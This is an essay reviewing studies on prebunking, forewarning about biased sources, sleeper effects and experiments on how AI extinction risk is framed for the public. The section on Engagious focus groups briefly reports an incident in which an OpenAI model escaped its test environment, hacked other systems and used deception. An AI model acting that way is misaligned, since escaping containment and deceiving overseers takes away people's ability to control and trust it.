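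However, the bias measure *B*″ can also rise when a reader becomes more discerning. In the invented example, it rises from −0.45 to 0 although that reader accepts as many true headlines as before. The largest real group shows the same pattern. Its hit rate hardly changed and its false-alarm rate fell, as should happen after a successful lesson. The objection to this result is that the researchers invented the false headlines but took the true ones from major news events. A player who has grown suspicious of everything will probably still accept a story that led the news for weeks.

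*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reported new data with a larger number of true items. Four teams of Canadian undergraduates tested 353 students, who rated 24 false and 8 true tweets before and after playing either *Bad News* or *Tetris*. Among *Bad News* players, belief fell in both the false tweets (*d* = 0.58) and the true ones (*d* = 0.51). They did not get better at telling true tweets from false ones, and a Bayesian test favoured no effect over an effect by about eight to one.

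One experiment in India had found a much larger gain in discernment, with a *d* of 0.45 among 1,002 people. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indians and swapped the sets for half of them. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and response bias didn't change significantly either. Their sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

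### The reply

Defenders of inoculation responded with a larger analysis that used the critics' method. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that both games and videos made participants better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical overall.

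Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* calls the result fairly decisive but notes that all the data came from the extended research group that promotes inoculation. If the group's experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the flaw. Stafford still moved some way back towards thinking inoculation works, which seems a reasonable response to 33 experiments, even related ones.

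Another meta-analysis of similar size reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people less willing to accept claims as true, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without changing how readily they accepted claims. This suggests some participants could already tell true from false better than their unpaid answers indicated.

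Part of the added suspicion may come from the experiments themselves. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, raises this possibility because many studies show participants unusual proportions of true and false items. In the Canadian replications, three in four tweets were false, and participants might have noticed this and become warier. The high proportion of false tweets can't be the whole explanation, since the students who played *Tetris* saw the same tweets and their response bias rose much less.

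The two sides also sometimes measure different skills, because recognising an emotional appeal is not the same as knowing whether its claim is true. A true warning about a house fire, for example, will probably be emotional too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify the technique, but helped them judge truth only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

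Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to avoid adding distrust by telling people that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. They assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. The fullest briefing taught 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, and included that reminder. Participants then rated how believable they found 7 true and 13 false claims on a seven-point scale.

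The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which could be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.80, and almost nothing on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every condition, so the briefings caused no detectable cynicism, with or without the reminder. The reminder mattered more when Guo and colleagues gave the same material to language models. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at separating true from false claims when given only the list of strategies, because it rated true claims lower. With the reminder added, it did better than with no briefing.

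Together, these studies make it likely that some forms of prebunking improve discernment a little, at least on the kinds of items their designers test. They also show that people believing false claims less is poor evidence of better judgement unless the same people have also rated true claims.

### When nobody has the answer key

Researchers can measure discernment only if they know which items are true. Guo and colleagues could count false alarms because they had a language model write the false claims. Nobody can establish in the same way whether advanced AI will probably cause human extinction or almost certainly won't. Researchers can check some statements in the debate, such as what a survey of AI researchers found or what a company's chief executive said. On the question of extinction, they can measure whether a prebunk made people harder to persuade, but not whether it improved their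 judgement.

Inoculation can work against true claims as well as false ones, because the method doesn't require the opposing argument to be wrong. A prepared answer can help people resist an argument even if the answer is bad. One of the beliefs McGuire successfully protected in 1961 was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, which doctors no longer recommend for healthy people.

From the late 1980s, the communication researcher Michael Pfau and his colleagues applied inoculation to election campaigns and corporate advertising. The purpose was to preserve support for a candidate or company when critics attacked. Such attacks can be accurate, as when critics cite a senator's voting record, but a campaign can inoculate its supporters without first checking whether an attack is true.

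Either side of the argument about AI could teach newcomers to reject a weak version of the other's case. A group worried about catastrophe could warn them that they will hear that AI learns human values from human writing, and then refute a weak version of that claim. A sceptical group could do the same with the argument that developers don't understand their own systems. Each group would probably call this prebunking, and if both succeeded, their audiences would become more resistant to each other's best arguments.

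### Warning people about the speaker

A speaker can also prepare an audience without answering any argument, by forewarning people that a persuasive attempt is coming or that its source is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a forewarning about a source that was trying to correct mistakes.

In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could while staying truthful.

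Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing. Another quarter read an even-handed warning that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to prevent it. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The last group read this too, along with facts about Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each saw a genuine photograph of Altman with a politician they were likely to dislike.

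| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of participants who gave up their misconception altogether fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The even-handed warning made no detectable difference. It told people to be careful with AI in general, but gave no reason to think this chatbot was working against their side.

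None of these messages mentioned immigration or tax. Participants who read about Altman's donations resisted the chatbot's economic arguments more, although they had learned nothing about whether those arguments were sound. They also wrote longer replies and argued back more, but showed little sign of simply dismissing what the chatbot wrote. The claims about Altman were all true, and the researchers could make him look like an ally of either party by choosing which ones to include.

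The chatbot still changed many people's minds after the strongest warning, so this kind of forewarning reduces a persuasive source's influence but doesn't eliminate it. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured beliefs right after one short conversation. They also judged truth by the consensus among economists, a firmer standard than any available for AI catastrophe.

### "Sales pitch" and "industry interest"

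Newcomers have heard similar warnings about people who talk about AI risk. The communication professor Michael Serazio (2026) gives one in an October *Fortune* commentary titled *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that companies seeking enormous sums from investors need to be selling an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. On this argument, talk of doom helps to sell the product whether or not the speaker intends it to.

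Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic was widely reported in September, anticipated this reply and wrote in the resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio answers that the warnings can work as advertising even if the risks are real. That claim is more careful than the headline, and a reader who sees only the headline before encountering an argument about AI risk is forewarned without that qualification. Politico's September poll had shown that many people already held that view.

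People who play down the danger can likewise be dismissed as protecting an industry. Before reading a sceptical article, a newcomer might hear that its author owns shares in an AI company or wants to keep regulators away from one. Bolsen and colleagues' 2022 geoengineering experiment included such a charge against oil companies. It concerned who might gain, not whether reflecting sunlight would work.

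A speaker's motive matters when the listener is relying on the speaker's word. Suppose executives would issue a public warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't. For the earlier person who gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, their warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the estimate to about 43%. If the person learns that executives would warn investors and the public 60% of the time in either case, because it is good for business, the ratio falls to 1 and the estimate returns to 20%.

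The estimate should not fall below 20%, because learning that a warning is uninformative removes a reason to worry without giving any evidence of safety. A lower estimate would make sense only if executives were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. The same applies to reassurance. If an AI company would promise that its products are safe whether or not they were, the promise isn't evidence either way.

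An AI company can gain from frightening people if that makes its product look powerful, and from calming them if that keeps regulation away. A critic can therefore find a selfish motive behind whatever the company's executives say about the risk. Pointing to that motive does little to settle whether the alarming or the reassuring statements are true, unless the critic can show which motive is stronger.

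Arguments depend much less than testimony on who makes them, so calling a speaker self-interested doesn't refute them. Listeners have to trust the speaker to accept "I have seen the newest models and they scare me" or "I build these systems and they are harmless." But outsiders can look at the research and decide for themselves whether developers can explain the inner workings of their systems. They can also judge the sceptics' reply that people used plants and animals for millennia without understanding them. Philosophers with no AI products to sell were arguing that AI is dangerous long before the present investment boom, and many doubts about the danger also come from people with nothing to gain.

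In an intermediate case, a speaker with a stake in the outcome may offer only sound arguments but leave out the ones that point the other way. Knowing about that stake then gives the listener a good reason to look for the missing arguments, while dismissing the speaker's case as "just a sales pitch" encourages almost the opposite. Sincere people are also often wrong, so although Coxon's resignation makes it more likely that Coxon believes the warning, it doesn't establish that the warning is correct.

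### When the distrust fades and the message does not

Distrust of a source may wear off sooner than the memory of what the source said. A message that people at first discounted then becomes more persuasive over time, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes this process for news stories that carry a warning label. Readers discount the story because of the label, but the link between the two weakens in memory. When they later recall the story without the reason to doubt it, they may treat it as true.

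A reader's concern can grow over time if doubt about a source fades faster than the effect of its message. In a hypothetical example, an essay about AI catastrophe raises a reader's concern by 20 points, but news that its author is about to sell shares in an AI company lowers it by 15, leaving a net rise of 5. A month later, the essay retains 60% of its effect, or 12 points, while the doubt about the author retains 20%, or 3 points. The net rise is now 9 points, although the reader has learned nothing new.

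If the doubt had taken away only 5 points at the start, the rise would have shrunk from 15 points to 11, and there would be no sleeper effect. Nor would there be one if the reader remembered the doubt as well as they remembered the essay. A sleeper effect requires the doubt to suppress much of the message's influence at first, then lose more of its own influence than the message does.

Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín's 2004 meta-analysis fits this reasoning. It found that persuasion increased over time when both the arguments and the reason for discounting them had a strong initial effect. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they read the message before learning the reason to discount it.

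*The continued influence effect and situation models* offers an explanation for why that order matters. People who know from the start that a source is unreliable take this into account as they read. People who find out afterwards have already formed their understanding of the text, and they store the fact about the source separately, so the two can become disconnected in memory. On this account, a reader who enjoys an essay on AI risk and then hears that it was marketing may grow more worried over the following months as they forget where it came from. A reader of a sceptical essay may similarly forget that its author worked for the industry. Someone who heard "sales pitch" or "industry interest" first would be less likely to lose their distrust, because it shaped how they read the argument.

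## Experiments on how AI risk is framed

Researchers have studied message order, inoculation and distrust mostly on topics such as health care, climate change and election fraud. Experiments on AI usually test only whether a warning or a promise changes people's answers immediately after they read it. One team also compared the two orders, but reported the result only in an endnote.

### A single sentence about the end of humanity

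For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else. One group also read that some people say AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems" (the study's social progress frame). Another group also read that some people say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (its Pandora's box frame). The last group read both sentences in random order.

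Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI. The researchers reverse-scored the answers about a ban and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI. The average was 2.59 after the sentence about progress, 2.41 after the one about danger, 2.55 after both and 2.50 in the control group. Scores differed significantly between the progress and danger groups, with a *d* of 0.17. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and participants who read both sentences did not differ significantly from those who read only one.

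These questions measure opinions about policy, not beliefs about catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI could end humanity may want more public money for research, for instance to make AI safer.

In an endnote, Bingaman and colleagues compared people who had read both sentences in different orders and found no significant difference in support. This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter. Each order had only about 236 people, so the test would probably have missed a difference of less than about 0.2 points. Among people who read just one sentence, support differed by only 0.18 points between the two opposite sentences. Participants who read both also did so within seconds and answered at once, and Miller and Campbell found no clear order effect under those conditions either.

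The researchers also varied the pictures beside the text. Some participants saw none, some saw an Amazon smart speaker and Apple's Siri logo, some saw two personal robots, and some saw menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw the Amazon and Apple pictures, and lowest (2.22) among people who read about the end of humanity and saw the film machines.

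That gap of about half a point is between the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of roughly 120 people each, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points. Still, the highest and lowest groups are the combinations one would expect. A film image may have little effect on a newcomer's opinion until somebody makes a claim that fits it.

### Longer articles and larger effects

In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers gave people whole articles instead of single sentences. They surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. The control group read only a definition of AI. A second group also read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The rest read a 405-word article about risks in the same areas, such as students no longer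 learning to write. The table shows how much each average differed from the control group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Opinion | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
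| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Science solves problems more than it creates them | No significant change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The article on risks changed general opinions of AI two to three times as much as the article on benefits did. Bolsen and colleagues found a similar imbalance with geoengineering. The researchers give identical figures for the balance of benefits and risks and for support, which may be a copying error. The article on risks also made people less confident in science generally, so a first warning about AI might influence opinions on subjects it doesn't mention.

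The effects are probably smaller for ordinary readers than for those in the study. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The final analysis included 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the groups started out equal in size, the researchers lost about a third of the readers, presumably the least patient, so the control group is no longer a fully fair comparison. The difference between the two articles' effects is more reliable because the same rule applied to both.

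The questions covered general attitudes to AI and included none about extinction. No participant read both articles, and everyone answered the questions only once, so the experiment did not test whether the order of the articles matters or whether their effects last. The researchers recommend testing competing messages in future work.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often object that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. If so, someone who heard the extinction argument first might take those harms less seriously. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in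 advance.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, either all about existential risks, all about present harms or all about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

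Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years and the impact they would have. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses and could expect three or four to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted the *p*-values upwards.

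| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
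| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes for present harms are positive, though most of these could be due to chance. If the critics were right, the changes should be negative. The only negative change, a fall of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely.

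This answers the objection for people's worries, but it is less informative about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. A survey participant can give two dangers a high rating without having to choose between them, but a committee that uses its only hearing to discuss extinction has none left for biased hiring software.

The headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the outcome, so a higher rating might mean that people thought a catastrophe was more likely, or only that they thought it was possible. After February, Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity and added the separate ratings of likelihood and impact. Their experiments do not test whether the effect lasted, or how people would have reacted to existential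 headlines after reading about present harms.

### Describing AI as a tool that people control

Some communicators would rather not introduce newcomers to AI through the risk of extinction. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious like humans. The institute, a nonprofit that researches how to talk about social issues, wants the public to focus on biased data and the harm it does to poor and minority communities. It reports that people could do so more easily with their "existential fears pushed to the background".

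There is little evidence for that effect on people's fears. It comes mainly from interviews, preliminary testing and focus groups, in which people who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured. In the pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the same questions again. Their understanding improved on average, but the survey had no group that answered twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the questions.

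FrameWorks Institute also ran three larger experiments, which randomly assigned a total of 7,867 Americans to read a message or, in the control groups, nothing. The results were published in 2026, but the data were collected between July 2022 and March 2023, so the earliest participants answered before ChatGPT was released. Two messages about the people who build and operate AI reduced agreement with the claim that AI doesn't need humans, one by 4.4% and the other by 6.2%. Only one of these changes was significant at the usual threshold. A message describing AI as an "echo" of society's biases increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. The increase was 6.5% when the message also mentioned powerful people, and 1.8% when it didn't, which could be due to chance.

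None of these experiments included a follow-up or a question about extinction, so they cannot show whether the recommended definition changes beliefs about catastrophe, even briefly.

The definition is also a problem as a first exposure, because the arguments listed by AI Impacts do not require AI to be conscious. A chess program can defeat a person without being conscious, and a far more capable system could pursue a harmful aim in the same way. A newcomer who learns that AI isn't conscious can reject some science fiction, but may think the same fact answers the serious argument. The definition could then inoculate them against that argument. By adding that humans control AI, the definition also assumes that they will continue to, which is one of the main points in dispute.

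### Which messages people say would make them act

Campaigners often test messages by asking people which ones they find most compelling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

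This method is maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

If a message appears 1,000 times and people choose it 300 times as the most compelling and 200 times as the least, it scores +0.10. The forced choice stops people from giving every message the highest rating, as they might on an ordinary rating scale.

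Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also scored well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-scoring theme in all demographic groups, but the detailed results place it fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups. Weapons of mass destruction, another possible route to catastrophe, scored higher than existential risk. With only three messages on each theme, a single sentence could make a large difference to a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme's average was zero.

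The scores show how the messages compare with each other, not whether any of them persuades people. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance around zero whether all the messages are persuasive or none are. If everyone found a warning about extinction very compelling and a warning about jobs slightly more so, the jobs warning would win every time the two appeared together, and their scores could end up far apart.

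People may also misjudge what influences them, as some participants did in the shopping experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues. The Seismic test had no control group and did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after a message, so its results cannot show whether its participants made the same mistake.

Even a perfect measure of which message makes people act would not show which one changes their beliefs. Someone may accept that AI could cause extinction but not sign a petition because they doubt it would help. Someone else may sign one about children and chatbots without having any opinion on extinction. Jain's poll found a similar gap between what voters believed and what they prioritized. The winning theme may not lead to action either. People in the Seismic focus groups cared about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

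Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction do badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. The message test did not examine any of these explanations. They also discuss a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced public opinion on nuclear war. They reply that people then knew about Hiroshima and many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a real AI incident should make warnings of catastrophe easier to believe.

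### From job losses to catastrophe

Focus groups in 2026 gave some support to that idea. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions, in late July and August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they listen.

Engagious expected people to accept warnings of catastrophe more readily if the speaker began with problems they already worried about. The script it now recommends starts with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moves to emerging problems, catastrophe and finally proposals for regulation.

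In July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, Engagious replaced these citations with an account of a recent incident named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the warning now seemed plausible to people, rather than scaremongering.

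The incident may well have made the difference, but these sessions cannot establish that. Engagious describes no control group or randomised order, and does not say how many people took part. It also made other changes for the August round, acknowledging in the script that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The news had also changed between rounds, and small groups can differ by chance.

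The sessions are even less informative about the sequence, because Engagious does not report that anyone heard about catastrophe first. A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups would hear about the executives' warnings and two about the incident. In each pair, one group would hear about present problems first and the other about catastrophe first. Researchers could then compare the two sequences and check whether the incident mattered more in one than in the other. No such test could settle whether it is honest to begin with jobs when the speaker's main concern is extinction.

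Letting a sceptic reply would also be useful. Engagious tested an opposing script, but its arguments were about longer lives, more food, a stronger economy and patient tutoring, and participants found many of them weak. The published summary includes no alternative explanation of the incident, such as that developers learn from such failures and fix them. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, a reply like that could reverse what people concluded from the incident.

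In July, participants supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. A campaign could therefore win support for regulation without changing anyone's beliefs about extinction, and a poll on regulation would be a poor way to tell whether those beliefs had changed.

### Newcomers and the passage of time

A message probably changes opinion more when more of its audience is new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, found smaller increases in estimated risk among people who already knew more about the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles on AI safety became only slightly more concerned, and the change could have been due to chance. Both results could be due to pretreatment, meaning that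 earlier exposure had already changed people's opinions, although some experts may instead have considered the arguments and rejected them.

The randomised experiments on AI headlines and articles all took place before catastrophic risk was widely covered in the news in September 2026. If researchers repeated them now, the effects might be smaller because participants had already seen similar coverage (pretreatment), or larger because the public pays more attention to the subject.

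None of the framing experiments surveyed the same people again weeks later. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reported that 500 people's average estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they saw news items about AI. It did not measure how long the increase lasted, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist.

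*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a more recent study of persuasion, found that effects faded much faster. Conversations with an AI initially changed attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, but the effect was only 1.9 points at follow-up. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

If the quarter-point effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines faded as much as the effect of the AI conversations, about 0.04 points would remain. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a follow-up study would need around 14,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect that small. Researchers who want to know whether the effect of a first warning lasts would do better to start with a longer message and recruit people who have not yet heard the argument.

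## Arguments for AI risk, with and without counterarguments

People learn from headlines and slogans that someone fears a catastrophe, but rarely learn why. In a few smaller studies, people said how likely a catastrophe seemed both before and after they were given the reasons. These experiments are weak, and most had no control group, but they resemble a first exposure more closely than the framing experiments do.

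### Eleven short texts

While compiling its list of arguments in 2024, AI Impacts tested them on Americans. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of a "small and scrappy poll", with about 570 participants in all and 500 in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

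In the first round of AI Impacts' survey, people who had just read an argument for the risk mostly lowered their estimates of it, often after rating the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts came to suspect that the counterarguments listed under each argument were causing the drop, and left them out of the second and fourth rounds.

| What participants read | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
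|---|---|---|---|
| Argument with counterarguments (40 people) | 7 people (17.5%) | 12 people (30%) | 21 people (52.5%) |
| Argument alone (main round, 500 people) | 20% | 65% | 15% |

In the main round, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. About the same share of people became more worried with or without counterarguments. But most people who read an argument alone kept their first answer, while more than half of those who also read counterarguments lowered theirs. Perhaps the counterarguments mainly gave unconvinced readers a reason to worry less. Forty people is a very small sample, though, and AI Impacts compared different rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments.

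Some of the changes are surely noise. Someone who has hardly thought about a question may answer 10%, and five minutes later 15%, without having learned anything. Noise produces about as many rises as falls, so it could explain why a third of the people in the main round changed their answers, but it does not easily explain a split of 21 to 7, which chance would produce only about once in 80 attempts. Noise could more easily explain the main round's split of roughly 100 rises to 75 falls, since chance would produce a gap that large about once in 15 attempts.

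Noise also causes regression to the mean. People whose first answer was unusually high for them will probably give a lower one next time, whatever they read in between. So in an analysis of only the participants who began above 50%, arguments for the risk would tend to appear reassuring.

The answer format also affected the results. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Button users gave much lower initial estimates. AI Impacts also had to turn each range into a single number to calculate the average rise of 1.3 points, and a different method might have added or removed much more than that.

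One of the eleven texts was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only discussed how much AI might contribute to music production. It ranked third from the top for being compelling but third from the bottom for raising estimates. Readers may have found it convincing as a claim about music, but the mismatch means that ratings of this kind are a poor measure of persuasion. Two of the actual arguments did even worse than the control at raising estimates, which is more troubling for the arguments themselves.

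The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example because AI makes events move too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species or agent came next. This ranking is fragile because only about 45 people read each text. If a fifth of them raised their estimates, that is nine people, so two or three different answers could move an argument several places.

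The argument from expert opinion came last, although people who warn about the risk use it constantly. It gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, which could reasonably reassure a reader who started at 24%. Expert opinion did better in a pilot study of 100 people reported in *Effective AI Outreach* by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. Each participant read one of four texts, and the one about experts' views did about as well as the others. Overall, 79% of participants said the reading had made them more concerned.

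That is four times the share who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts poll, but the two figures measure different things. Wilson asked participants only after they had read the text whether it had changed their concern. People who say that a text affected them might still have given the same probability before and after reading it. Three of the five answers were degrees of "more concerned", and only one was "less concerned". Twenty of the participants were also Wilson's friends and relatives.

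A commenter on the AI Impacts results found it embarrassing that counterarguments had reversed the effect so dramatically, and suggested adding a response to each one. The reversal could be rational. Someone who vaguely assumed the case for catastrophe was strong, then read a short argument followed by sensible objections, may have learned that the case was weaker than they thought. But the counterarguments also came last and went unanswered, which should favour them if recency matters. AI Impacts did not test the opposite order.

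### An hour with one speaker

At a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, the audience heard common objections together with answers from the speaker, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares talked for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised the objections in a conversation of about 35 minutes. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

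*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares survey answers given before and after the event by 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Each person chose one of seven ranges for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies continue largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range afterward and six chose a lower one, a split too uneven to attribute to chance.

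| How much they had heard before | People | Higher | Same | Lower | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Those who had heard only a little before gained 0.80 points.

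The audience was unusual in that its average estimate was already about 50% on arrival, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5% in answer to a similar question. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hearing a persuasive speaker in person and then answering the same questions again. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average rise is too high. There was no follow-up survey weeks later. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves, although they did report that none of the self-described experts had moved towards the speaker's view.

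The decline from +12 to −4 is weak evidence that a first exposure has the most influence, because only one of the 89 people had heard nothing about the subject before. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. People whom Soares had just persuaded might have underestimated how much they had already heard, and people he hadn't persuaded might have overestimated it, which could produce such a decline even if familiarity made no difference.

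Even if the pattern is real, pretreatment does not easily explain it. If the more familiar attendees had once reacted as the newcomers did, and the change had lasted, they should have arrived more worried, but all the groups started with similar estimates. After the event, the less familiar attendees were more worried. Newcomers may react strongly to their first good talk, then return toward their earlier views as they learn more. Alternatively, the talk may have attracted only those newcomers who were already anxious, which would hide the effect of earlier exposure on everyone else.

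The ten experts are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if each had been as likely to choose a higher range as the people who had heard a great deal, there would have been about a one in twelve chance that none of them did.

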